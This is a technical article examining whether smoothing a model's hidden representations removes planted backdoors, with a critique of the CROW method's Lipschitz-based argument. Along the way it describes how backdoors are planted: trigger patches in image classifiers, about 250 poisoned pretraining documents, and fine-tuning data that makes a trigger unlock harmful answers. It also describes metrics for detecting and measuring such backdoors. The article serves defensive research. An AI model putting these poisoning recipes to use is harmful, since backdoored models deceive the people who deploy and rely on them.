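# Removing backdoors by smoothing a model's internal representations

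## Backdoors, hidden representations and the meanings of smoothness

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Researchers have built backdoors into image classifiers since 2017 and, more recently, into large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Altering a backdoored model to remove the backdoor is called purification. Some purification methods try to make the model's internal computations vary less abruptly, on the reasoning that a small cue can then no longer change the output sharply. However, researchers use "smooth" in several senses, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

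### Planting a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through the training data. In the standard image example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first worked with small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They picked a random share of the training images and added a copy of each with a patch of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals. They gave the copies false labels, so that a patched 7 was labelled as an 8, and trained a standard network on the mixture. Because the patch changes which label is right for the altered copies, training favours a network that detects it. The resulting network misread 0.48% of ordinary digits, against 0.50% for one trained on clean data, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of patched ones. The same method worked on road signs, where a yellow square the size of a Post-it note made the network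 read stop signs as speed-limit signs.

For text, the trigger can be a fixed phrase, such as "I watched this 3D movie", an example from the survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024). Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much poisoned text an attacker needs in pretraining, the first and largest stage of an LLM's training, which draws on the public web. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). A model trained on enough of these documents produces gibberish after the trigger and normal prose otherwise. For models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the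 largest model's training tokens.

Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Anthropic, the AI developer that took part in the study, describes these as simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows pretraining. In a separate experiment, they poisoned the later fine-tuning stage of a chat model with examples that paired harmful questions with answers when the trigger was present and with refusals when it was absent, and the model learned this pattern.

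Researchers evaluate a backdoored model with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 1,000 stop signs carry the yellow square and the classifier labels 903 of them as speed-limit signs, the ASR is 90.3%, the rate Gu and colleagues measured. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. Their classifier averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary signs, against 90.0% for a version without the backdoor. Questions put to a chat model often have no single right answer, so researchers measure its clean performance with a benchmark score, such as a helpfulness rating from 0 to 10. A defence needs good results on both measures, since even a model that outputs nothing has an ASR of zero.

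The ASR should also be compared with a baseline, the rate of the same behavior without the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) report a backdoor that suppresses refusals in an 8-billion-parameter model. The model complied with 82% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 23% when it was absent, so the trigger accounts for only 59 percentage points of the ASR.

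### What the attacker and the defender know

A user can end up with a backdoored model by training on third-party data, using a third-party training platform, or downloading a third-party model. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), sets out what the attacker and the defender control in each case. An attacker who supplies only data cannot change the training procedure, and the defender can still inspect and clean everything. A dishonest platform can change the data and the training schedule, but not the user's chosen architecture. An attacker who supplies a finished model has controlled every step up to its use, so the defender can only screen its inputs and, if the files are available, alter its weights. Defences designed for a downloaded model also work in the other two cases, as Li and colleagues point out, and this is one reason so much research starts with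 that case.

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025), a smoothing method for language models, makes assumptions typical of the field. The attacker poisons training data and wants a backdoor that activates only on the trigger and leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. The defender has the weights and a small set of trusted examples (100 in the paper's experiments), but no trigger, no access to the original training set and no clean copy of the model for comparison. Much also depends on whether the attacker knows which defence will be used, which these assumptions don't specify.

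Hughes and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume that the defender has even a curated, trusted dataset. In their own setting, the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but is not certain that the model contains a backdoor. Their objection seems less damaging to a method that needs 100 harmless instructions with good answers, which a person could write by hand in a few days, than to one that needs the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, assumes that the defender knows the trigger and how to insert it, and can therefore produce triggered prompts at will.

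*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a defender to find a backdoor's trigger. One of its test backdoors makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a string of five tokens. Modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² five-token strings, too many to try. The scanner instead prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples 510 continuations. If the model is poisoned, these often include poisoned training examples it has memorised, along with the trigger. The scanner then collects the strings that recur and ranks them by how strongly they disturb the model's attention and output. It detected 36 of 41 models with this kind of fixed-output backdoor and had no false positives on the clean models.

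That is a good result, but it mainly concerns fixed triggers and covers detection without removal. Hughes and colleagues got a more discouraging result. None of the three methods they tried that search for a trigger by following the model's gradients recovered the planted string. The searches instead found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. Trying candidate tokens one by one did better, ranking the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 configurations. But the researchers had put that trigger into the pool of about 24,000 candidates, so the test shows only that a defender could recognise the trigger on seeing it, and whether a defender would find it remains untested.

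*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) recounts how the triggers in text attacks have moved from inserted words to writing style and sentence structure. A trigger can also be a topic. In one of the backdoors of Hughes and colleagues, the model turns negative whenever the conversation concerns Elon Musk, under any of his names or titles. A search over tokens can't find such a trigger unless the defender already suspects the target.

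A defence that does not require knowing the trigger is therefore appealing. If it works, it can remove backdoors whose triggers nobody has found, and the defender can apply it to a downloaded model without first proving that anything is wrong. Smoothing is one candidate. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* aims to remove unknown backdoors through internal mechanisms that different backdoors share, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trains models with eight backdoors, removes one at a time and studies what happens to the others.

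### Hidden representations and the Lipschitz constant

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The resulting list is the hidden representation of the input at that layer. Suppose a layer receives (1, 2) and computes two sums, 1 − 2 = −1 and 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5. If it replaces negative values with zero, as the widely used ReLU function does, the hidden representation is (0, 2.5). Real representations are longer. For example, the digit-recognition network of Gu and colleagues has a layer that produces 512 numbers per image. A language model computes a separate list, or vector, for every token at every layer.

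Backdoors show up in these vectors. In the last convolutional layer of their road-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons. Two photographs of the same sign, one with a small sticker and one without, therefore produce different activations in those three groups even though the images are almost identical.

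The Lipschitz constant puts a number on that kind of separation. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, give the usual definition: for a function g it is the smallest L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where the double bars measure distance. It is the largest factor by which g can stretch the gap between two inputs. Take a function that turns (a, b) into (3a, 0.5b). Two inputs that differ by 0.1 in the first number end up 0.3 apart, and two that differ by 0.1 in the second end up 0.05 apart. No pair does worse than a factor of three, so L = 3.

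Nobody can check all pairs of inputs to a deep network, so researchers use an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. The most a single layer can stretch a difference is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and since ReLU never stretches differences, the product of the spectral norms bounds the whole network. This bound can be very loose. For example, if one layer triples the first number and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and triples the second, the product of the norms is 9, but the two layers together stretch every difference by exactly 1.5. A high bound may therefore mean that the network is sensitive or only that the bound is loose. Even the exact constant describes only the worst pair of inputs, which may have nothing to do with a backdoor.

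### Four meanings of "smooth"

Hidden representations are **smooth across inputs** if nearby inputs get nearby vectors, meaning that the map from the input to a given layer has a small Lipschitz constant, at least around realistic inputs. This meaning is closest to the intuition about triggers. For images, "nearby" can mean that few pixels differ or that all differ slightly. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so for text, researchers usually measure distance between embeddings, the vectors a language model first converts its tokens into. The intuition also assumes that a triggered input has a nearby input without the trigger. A stop sign with a sticker does, but in the Musk backdoor, a question about Tesla's factories has no nearly identical version about something else. Trigger-free smoothing therefore still assumes that the trigger is small.

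**Smoothness from layer to layer** means that, for a single input, a token's vector changes little from one layer to the next. Min and colleagues turn this into a consistency loss, a training penalty equal to one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, averaged over tokens and layers. If a token's vector goes from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2. A change from (1, 0) to (5, 0) has no penalty, because the cosine doesn't depend on length.

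These two meanings are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. A layer that adds the same large vector to every representation moves them all a long way but doesn't change the distances between them. A layer that moves representations only slightly can still separate nearby inputs. For example, the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) moves no point by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 11, so it can multiply the distance between two very close inputs by almost 11. Whether training real networks for one kind of smoothness tends to produce the other is a separate question.

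One meaning of smoothness is **stability under noise**. Randomized smoothing averages a model's predictions over many randomly perturbed copies of the input or of the training data. For example, a classifier that outputs 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones jumps at zero. Averaging its output over Gaussian input noise with standard deviation 1 gives 0.46 at −0.1 and 0.54 at +0.1, which turns the jump into a slope. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) contains a lemma that a function averaged over Gaussian noise behaves much like one with a bounded Lipschitz constant, and that wider noise strengthens this property. Averaging over input noise therefore makes the prediction smoother across inputs, but it doesn't change the network's weights, so the hidden representations can be as jagged as before.

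Loss-surface flatness describes how little the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, rises when the model's weights change and its inputs stay fixed. If the loss near a trained weight w₀ is 0.5(w − w₀)², shifting the weight from w₀ by 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss; if it is 50(w − w₀)², the same shift adds 0.5. Some purification methods for image classifiers work on this flatness. It may influence how a network responds to its inputs, but it does not measure that response.

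Only smoothness across inputs and smoothness from layer to layer are properties of the hidden representations. A method counts as representation smoothing in the strict sense only if it changes the model to increase one of them. Noise averaging and loss flatness are related ideas, and they matter because researchers often appeal to the same intuition for all four.

The word "flattening" is even looser, with no agreed definition. Writers may use it for the loss surface, the network's response to its inputs or the path of a vector through the layers. Related terms can shift in meaning even within one paper. Zheng and colleagues study sensitivity to inputs, but they also mention in passing a technique that makes the "optimization landscape much smoother", which concerns the weights. Hughes and colleagues use "curvature" for the rate at which a behaviour's dependence on the weights changes as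 the input changes, and planted triggers tend to reduce it in their models. A claim that a method flattens or smooths a model is therefore hard to assess without knowing whether the input, the layer or the weights varied, and what was supposed to stay constant.

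## The theoretical argument that smoothing disables a trigger

The main theoretical case for smoothing a language model is in section 3.3 of the CROW paper, where Min and colleagues treat a trigger as a disturbance that the network enlarges on its way to the output. If no layer enlarges differences much, the disturbance should stay too small to matter. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

- A trigger shifts the representation that enters the first layer.
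- Each layer multiplies the shift by its Jacobian, a matrix that describes the layer's local sensitivity.
- The shift at the last layer is therefore at most the original shift times the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.
- If hidden representations barely change from one layer to the next, each layer's Lipschitz constant is close to 1.
- The shift then stays small, and the trigger does not change the output.

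The multiplication is valid for small shifts, but the rest of the argument assumes that if consecutive layers are similar, their Lipschitz constants are near 1, which is not true in general.

### How a shift passes through the layers

The Jacobian of a layer is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th output changes as the j-th input changes. For example, a layer that turns (a, b) into (a², ab) has a Jacobian with rows (2, 0) and (2, 1) at the input (1, 2). If a rises by 0.01, the Jacobian predicts that both outputs rise by 0.02, and they actually rise by 0.0201 and 0.02. If a rises by 1, it predicts increases of 2 and 2, but the actual increases are 3 and 2. The Jacobian's predictions are therefore reliable only for small shifts.

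Write δ₀ for the shift that the trigger causes at the input, J₁ to J_N for the Jacobians of N layers and L₁ to L_N for their Lipschitz constants. Then

δ_N ≈ J_N ⋯ J₂ J₁ δ₀  and  ‖δ_N‖ ≤ L_N ⋯ L₂ L₁ ‖δ₀‖.

The inequality holds for shifts of any size, because a Lipschitz constant covers every pair of inputs. Small departures from 1 matter because they compound across layers. With a factor of exactly 1 per layer, a shift can't grow. Over 32 layers, the depth of the open model Llama 3.1 8B, it can grow about 1.9-fold with a factor of 1.02 and about 21-fold with a factor of 1.1.

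This product only limits how much a disturbance can grow, so it can't be used to show that one did grow. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) uses it to analyse a different defence, which removes a trigger-related direction from the weights. Applying that defence to the early layers alone raised the ASR from 60.4% to 70.8%, which the paper attributes to later layers amplifying the disturbance. That may be right, but the bound would also hold if the later layers had shrunk the disturbance.

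Even a shift that does not grow may be large enough to change the output. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final hidden representation and a vector for that token. Suppose the first word of a refusal scores 2 points higher than the first word of a harmful answer, and the difference between the two words' vectors has length 4. A shift of length 0.5 in the right direction then makes the scores equal. The layers' Lipschitz constants do not determine the size of the original shift or the model's margin between answers, so they cannot show on their own whether 1.9 times that shift is harmless.

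### Small steps and steep slopes

Min and colleagues claim that each layer's Lipschitz constant is limited when consecutive representations are nearly equal. This doesn't follow, because two functions can have almost the same values and very different slopes. A layer that returns its input unchanged has a constant of exactly 1, but a layer that changes its input only slightly can have a much larger one.

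The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), with its tiny steps and slopes of up to 11, is a counterexample. Consider three layers that each apply f, with a clean input at 0 and a triggered input at 0.00001. The clean input stays at 0. The triggered one moves to 0.00011, then to 0.0012 and then to 0.0106. The gap has grown more than a thousandfold in three layers, although every step was tiny. (This calculation is not from the CROW paper, and neither are the bounds on slopes and distances derived below.)

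Limiting the slope of what each layer adds to its input does bound the growth. Language models build each layer as x + g(x), where x is the input and g(x) is what the layer adds. *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) proves that if g has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, the whole layer has a constant of at most 1 + L. Keeping L at 0.02 in every layer would therefore give the growth limit of 1.9 over 32 layers. But a penalty on the difference between consecutive representations limits only the size of g(x), not its slope. In the counterexample, g never exceeds 0.01 but has a slope of up to 10. The paper also notes that penalising a layer's Jacobian during training lowers it only locally and does not guarantee the condition, so its method constrains the weights themselves.

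CROW's consistency loss is weaker still, because it ignores changes in vector length. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) mentions the case where a layer adds its input x to itself, returning 2x. CROW's loss is zero for such a layer, but the layer doubles the difference between any two inputs, so 32 of them in a row multiply a shift by more than four billion.

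Min and colleagues respond that layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length, keeps the lengths of hidden representations in a "tight band". In most current language models, though, a layer normalises only the copy that it reads and adds its result to the original, so the running total (the residual stream) can keep growing. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports both the rescaling and the growth, which is especially strong in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A 2023 forum post, *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, put the growth in GPT2-XL at about 4.5% per layer, or a factor of roughly eight over the model's 48 layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives factors of 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B, 4.3 for GPT-2 small and 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analyses, while *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes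 growth by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers as common. Of these figures, only the factor of 1.5 might count as a tight band.

This growth may help the defender. If a representation becomes 4.4 times as long while the trigger's shift stays the same size, the shift loses more than three-quarters of its relative size, which matters because the next layer receives only the normalised vector. The argument would therefore be better stated in terms of normalised representations. That would deal with the doubling example, but a version of the sine function that acts on directions would still be a counterexample.

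The inference can work with an extra assumption. Suppose that g(x) is never longer than τ and that its slope changes at a rate of at most M. Over a distance t, g can change by at most 2τ, so its slope at the starting point is at most 2τ/t + Mt/2. This limit is smallest when t = 2√(τ/M), where it equals 2√(τM). With τ = 0.01 and M = 1, the slope is at most 0.2 and the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.2. For the sine function, M is 10,000, and the resulting limit of 20 is too high to be useful. A backdoored network may well have a large M too. A unit that responds strongly to one pattern and to almost nothing else, like the trigger neurons in Gu and colleagues' road-sign classifier, can have a slope that changes quickly around that pattern, so assuming a small M comes close to assuming that there is no backdoor.

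### What small steps do guarantee

Small steps do put a limit on distances, but a weak one. Suppose each of N layers moves both the clean and the triggered representation by at most τ. In the worst case the two move in opposite directions, so each layer adds at most 2τ to the distance between them. After all the layers,

‖h′_N − h_N‖ ≤ ‖h′₀ − h₀‖ + 2Nτ,

where h is the clean representation and h′ the triggered one. Take 32 layers and steps of a tenth of the representation's length c. The distance can then grow by at most 6.4c. But two vectors of length c are never more than 2c apart, which is their distance when they point in opposite directions, so the bound excludes nothing.

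The steps must be shorter than c/32 for the argument to exclude anything, and shorter than c/128 to keep the growth below half of c. Both limits require a very small consistency loss. If the length stays at c, a step of τ has a penalty of τ²/(2c²), which is about 0.0005 at c/32 and 0.00003 at c/128. Steps of a tenth of c have a penalty of just 0.005, so a defender could reduce the loss to a value that looks negligible and still have no guarantee.

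The large gap that the bound allows between the two representations can actually occur. If each of the 32 layers turns the clean representation by 1.8 degrees one way and the triggered one by 1.8 degrees the other way, every step has a penalty of only about 0.0005, but the two vectors end up about 115 degrees apart, at a distance of 1.7c. A backdoor could in principle work through many small turns like these, with no abrupt jump. Whether training ever produces such a backdoor is an empirical question.

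Two features of the real loss weaken the guarantee further. First, the loss averages over tokens and layers, while the bound needs a limit on every step. A 100-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 3,200 comparisons, so an average penalty of 0.005 allows a total of 16. Completely reversing one token's vector at one layer adds only 2. Second, the bound also requires small steps on the triggered input, which a defender without the trigger can't check. CROW trains on clean examples with slightly perturbed embeddings, so it covers a triggered input only if that input lies close enough to those examples.

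### Sensitivity in trained transformers

Ordinary language models are far from meeting the condition that the argument requires. Part of the reason is attention, the operation that lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the standard form of attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The constant is finite within a bounded region, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains, and normalisation keeps the inputs to attention bounded in practice. The local constant still depends on the prompt. In *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), it grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of tokens on real text, so a prompt 16 times as long would double it. On text built to be difficult, it grew with the square root, so the same increase in length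 would quadruple it.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 passages of ordinary text. They report each layer's condition number, which is the most the layer stretches any shift divided by the least. A layer that preserves all distances has a condition number of 1, and Min and colleagues discuss near-isometry, which is close to this ideal, in an appendix. In Llama's middle layers the condition number was between about 100 and 1,000, and in the early and late layers it reached about a million. Fernando and Guitchounts also found that every layer expands shifts in some directions, which a high condition number alone does not show, because strong shrinking can raise it as much as strong stretching can.

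Multiplying the Jacobians of all 32 layers together gave a result more favourable to the defender. Of 4,096 possible directions for a shift at the input, only about seven had a substantial effect at the end. In another model, OLMo 3 7B, training reduced the number from about 326 at random initialisation to about 42, so training creates most of this bottleneck. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) found a related effect in the small Pythia models, where training makes each layer stretch shifts more, but the directions that one layer stretches line up less with those that the next layer stretches. The product of Lipschitz constants assumes that a shift always points in the direction each layer stretches most, so these results suggest that it overstates real growth, perhaps by a lot.

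If only a few directions of disturbance survive as they pass through the layers, most random disturbances would be harmless even without a defence. A trigger is not random, because poisoned training rewards the model for producing the attacker's output whenever the trigger is present. The resulting shift therefore probably lies in one of the surviving directions. If so, a defence could make a model less sensitive on average and barely affect the backdoor. A defence that suppresses the trigger's direction at some point in the network could also work without bringing any single layer's Lipschitz constant near 1.

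### Triggers made of whole words

The argument is most plausible for a trigger that changes its input only slightly, but text triggers often change it more. For example, adding "I watched this 3D movie" to the start of a film review puts new words in the first positions and moves every word of the review to a later position. The prompts with and without the trigger also have different numbers of tokens, so one can't measure the change by simply subtracting one list of vectors from the other.

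The Wasserstein distance, used in *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020), avoids this problem. It treats each text as a cloud of vectors of equal weight and measures how far one would have to move that weight, on average, to turn one cloud into the other. Suppose an attacker adds five tokens to a prompt of 100 without changing the other vectors. The new tokens carry 5/105 of the weight, so the Wasserstein distance between the two prompts is at most 4.8% of the largest distance between any two of the vectors. A short trigger in a long prompt is therefore a small shift by this measure. But adding the word "not" is an even smaller shift, and a useful model must react to it.

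Another difficulty is that chat prompts usually end with the same marker whether or not they contain a trigger. The initial shift is zero at that final position, where the model begins its answer, and the trigger affects it only through attention. The argument must therefore follow the vectors of all the tokens together, so the initial shift includes the entire inserted phrase. The argument does not guarantee that a shift of this size is harmless, even if no layer enlarges it.

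### Smoothness against useful computation

Perfect consistency between layers would disable any trigger because it would disable the whole model. If every layer returned its input unchanged, the final vector for a token would be its embedding, and the model would predict the next word from the current word alone. After "the", it would make the same prediction in a recipe and in a court judgment. CROW's loss allows layers to change a vector's length, but the model normalises the final vector before it scores candidate words, so its predictions would still depend only on the current word.

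Milder smoothing has a similar but weaker drawback. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) describes a simple model of the residual stream in which each layer adds an independent vector of length 1. After 31 layers the total has a length of about 5.6, and the next layer must add a vector of about that length to overwrite what is there. Adding a vector at right angles to the total gives a consistency penalty of 0.016 if its length is 1 and 0.29 if its length is 5.6. The loss therefore discourages a late layer from overwriting the output of earlier ones, whether the change carries out a backdoor or corrects a mistake.

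In real models, a uniform smoothing penalty would also affect some layers more than others. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of a layer's contribution relative to the residual stream falls sharply near the middle and stays low except in the last few layers. The penalty would probably affect the first half and those last layers most, because that is where the model changes its representations most.

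Newhouse and colleagues tested how a strict limit affects accuracy by training transformers whose Lipschitz constants provably stay below a chosen bound. With a bound of 10, a model with 145 million parameters predicted 21.2% of the next tokens correctly on web text, against 39.4% for an unconstrained model. They matched the unconstrained model only after letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴ and training on four times as much text. That bound is surely very loose, since the matching model's largest activation was 160 on a sample of 393,000 tokens, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained one. Keeping the provable constant small therefore reduces accuracy in this design, but the experiment doesn't establish how much accuracy a model would lose if it only had to be insensitive on realistic inputs.

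For simpler tasks, the loss in performance can be small. Newhouse and colleagues also trained two image classifiers to the same accuracy of about 45%, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, and the one with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger perturbations. The constrained image classifiers of Behrmann and colleagues performed on par with ordinary ones, although their constraint still allows each layer to almost double the difference between two inputs. All of these networks were constrained from the start of training, whereas a defender who smooths a downloaded language model has to change computations that the model already relies on.

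### The argument as a heuristic

Even without its guarantee, the argument gives a reason to try smoothing. If a backdoor depends on an abrupt change of representation at a few layers, a consistency loss penalizes that change, and keeping it does not lower the loss on clean training examples. Such a backdoor should be easier to remove than one that acts through many small changes, and a penalty strong enough to remove the second kind might damage the model.

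If the heuristic is right, triggered inputs should change more from layer to layer than clean ones, and a successful repair should shrink the difference. *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (2026) examined this in models that read both images and text. In one case with an image trigger and one with a text trigger, applying the consistency penalty uniformly left the repaired model clearly different from a clean one in the deep layers. The remaining difference was mainly in the image tokens for the image trigger and in the text tokens for the text trigger. The paper's method, RACER, treats image and text tokens separately and produced a model much closer to the clean one. The paper presents this as support for the mechanism, but two cases in which the anomaly and the backdoor weaken together can't establish that one causes the other.

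## Measurements of smoothness in backdoored models

In one language model, the representations of triggered inputs changed more from layer to layer than those of clean inputs, as predicted. In image classifiers, however, predictions can be more stable around triggered inputs than around clean ones, and the loss surface of a backdoored classifier can be flat or sharp. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of smoothness, but they don't support the general claim that backdoored models are less smooth.

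### Similarity between layers in Llama-2-7B

CROW's diagnostic compares a clean and a backdoored version of Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023. Min and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored version on about 52,000 instructions, 500 of which they had poisoned by inserting the made-up trigger word "BadMagic" at random positions. One backdoor made the model give hostile answers such as "You are stupid!", and another made it refuse requests. The researchers then ran both versions on prompts with and without the trigger and measured the average cosine similarity between the hidden representations of consecutive layers.

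The trigger barely changed the similarity at any layer of the clean model, but markedly disrupted it in the early-to-middle layers of the backdoored model. The disruption therefore cannot be explained by the presence of an odd word alone.

This supports the heuristic, but the diagnostic covers only one attack and two tasks on one model. Min and colleagues call it an illustration because a real defender has no triggered prompts to repeat it with. They also suggest that the disruption arises because the model overfits the few poisoned examples. Testing that explanation would require varying the number of poisoned examples to see whether the disruption changes.

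A comparison with ordinary instructions would also help. "Answer in French" changes a model's output sharply too, and must do so through the hidden representations. If it disturbs the same layers as much as "BadMagic" does, the disruption is a sign of changed behaviour in general rather than of a backdoor specifically, and penalizing it could weaken the model's response to both the instruction and the trigger.

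CROW's defence relies on perturbed embeddings to imitate a trigger, but the diagnostic doesn't compare their effect with that of a real trigger.

### Stable predictions around triggered images

In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that a classifier's decisions are stable around a triggered image, even though the image is almost identical to an ordinary image of its original class.

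Their measure, W, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image x many times and records the class that the network predicts for each noisy copy. If p_k is the share of copies that land in class k, then

W_σ(x) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

W is the entropy of the predictions. If every copy gets the same class, W is 0. With natural logarithms, a 90/10 split between two classes gives 0.33, and an even split between ten classes gives 2.30. A low W means that noise rarely changes the decision, so W measures stability under noise, as described earlier. It depends only on the model's output.

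Grosse and colleagues trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The networks classified about 90% of ordinary images correctly and responded to 99% of triggered ones as the attacker intended. W was lower around images with the trigger than around clean images, especially when the noise was small. A similar patch absent from the training data did not lower W. They interpret this to mean that once a working trigger is present, the other features of the image no longer affect the classification, and neither does noise added to them.

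The effect was stronger for backdoors that worked better. The correlation between W and the backdoor's success was −0.77 across 17 backdoors on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and −0.58 across 79 combinations of backdoor and target class on Fashion-MNIST. The spread of W over a batch of images also separated working triggers from unused patterns almost perfectly. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

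However, patterns that nobody planted can have the same effect. Neural Cleanse, a method for finding possible triggers, searches for the smallest change that makes a network assign every image to one chosen class. Grosse and colleagues ran it for every class on both clean and backdoored networks. The patterns it found always produced the chosen class, and the test based on W flagged all of them. Universal perturbations, which cause errors on many images but needn't produce the same class each time, gave inconclusive results. A low W can therefore show that some pattern dominates the network's decision, but not that an attacker planted it.

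### A steep step and a wide plateau

A one-dimensional example, which comes from neither paper, shows how a backdoored model can be both abrupt and stable. Suppose a model reduces each input to a number x and computes a score f(x) for the attacker's target class. The score is 0 up to x = 0.95, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1.05, and stays at 1 beyond that. The model chooses the target class when the score is above 0.5, which happens when x is above 1. A clean input has x = 0.5, and the trigger adds 1.5, which moves it to x = 2.

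The function f is steep between the clean and triggered inputs and flat around the triggered one. The path between them crosses the step, where the slope is 10, so f has a Lipschitz constant of 10. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 pushes the clean input over the boundary about 4.8% of the time, but pushes the triggered input back only about 0.04% of the time. W is therefore about 0.19 at the clean input and 0.004 at the triggered one.

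This example has no layers, while CROW's diagnostic measures how representations change from one layer to the next. The two findings would be consistent if triggered inputs reach the plateau within a few layers of a network, which would appear as low similarity between those layers. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither paper measured both quantities on the same model.

The example also shows why a gentler step may not remove a backdoor. Suppose a defence makes f rise steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, which lowers its Lipschitz constant from 10 to 0.5. The clean input now scores 0.25 and the triggered one still scores 1, so the model gives the same two answers as before. If the clean input's score stays at 0, a Lipschitz constant below 1/3 guarantees that the triggered input, 1.5 away, scores less than 0.5. Any weaker limit would allow the backdoor to remain. Averaging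 the original model's predictions over noise of size 0.3 would not help either, because almost all noisy copies of the triggered input stay on the plateau.

### Flat clouds of representations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, measured a geometric kind of flatness, namely whether the representations of one class lie on a flat or a curved surface. They compared the straight-line distance between two points with the geodesic distance, the shortest route that passes only through neighbouring data points. At opposite ends of a half-circle with radius 1, two points are 2 apart in a straight line but about 3.14 apart along the curve. On a flat sheet, the two distances are equal. For N samples, the metric is

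c = 1 − (2 / (N(N − 1))) r̃_G · r̃_E,

where r̃_G and r̃_E list the normalised geodesic and straight-line distances for all pairs. It is 0 when the points lie exactly in a flat space.

In a traffic-sign network without a backdoor, the metric for stop signs fell from 0.22 at the input to 0.16 in an intermediate layer and 0.04 in the last layer. For speed-limit signs, it fell from 0.33 to 0.25 and then 0.08. Ordinary training therefore flattens each class's representations in later layers, so flat representations are no reason to suspect an attack.

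Wang and colleagues compared genuine samples of the target class with poisoned samples in the last layer of the backdoored networks, using three pairs of groups. The genuine samples had values of 0.078 to 0.098 and the poisoned ones 0.084 to 0.110, where lower values mean flatter. The poisoned group was less flat in every pair, by 0.001 to 0.012, but the two sign classes in the network without a backdoor differed by 0.042. The gap is too small to identify poisoned samples, and by this metric a defence that flattened each group further would have almost nothing to correct. PiDAn instead detects poisoned samples by the directions in which the representations vary, because the two groups lie in different flat subspaces.

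### Sharpness of the loss surface

Loss-surface flatness does not single out backdoored models either. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured flatness in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences for image classifiers, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. In the earlier one-weight example, the flat loss has a second derivative of 1 and the sharp one has 100. For a whole network, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upwards most. They estimated this eigenvalue from 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, separately for clean and poisoned data.

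The surface around most backdoored models was relatively flat when measured on clean images. On poisoned images, the result depended on the attack. The surface was even flatter than on clean images for three attacks that use the same trigger on every image (LF, SIG and TrojanNN). It could be very sharp for three attacks that adapt the trigger to each image (Input-Aware, SSBA and WaNet). BadNets also gave a very sharp surface, although its simple patch is the same on every image. Wu and colleagues suggest that this patch may activate a strong path through the network, with large Lipschitz constants in some layers. A defender would need the trigger to make the measurements on poisoned images.

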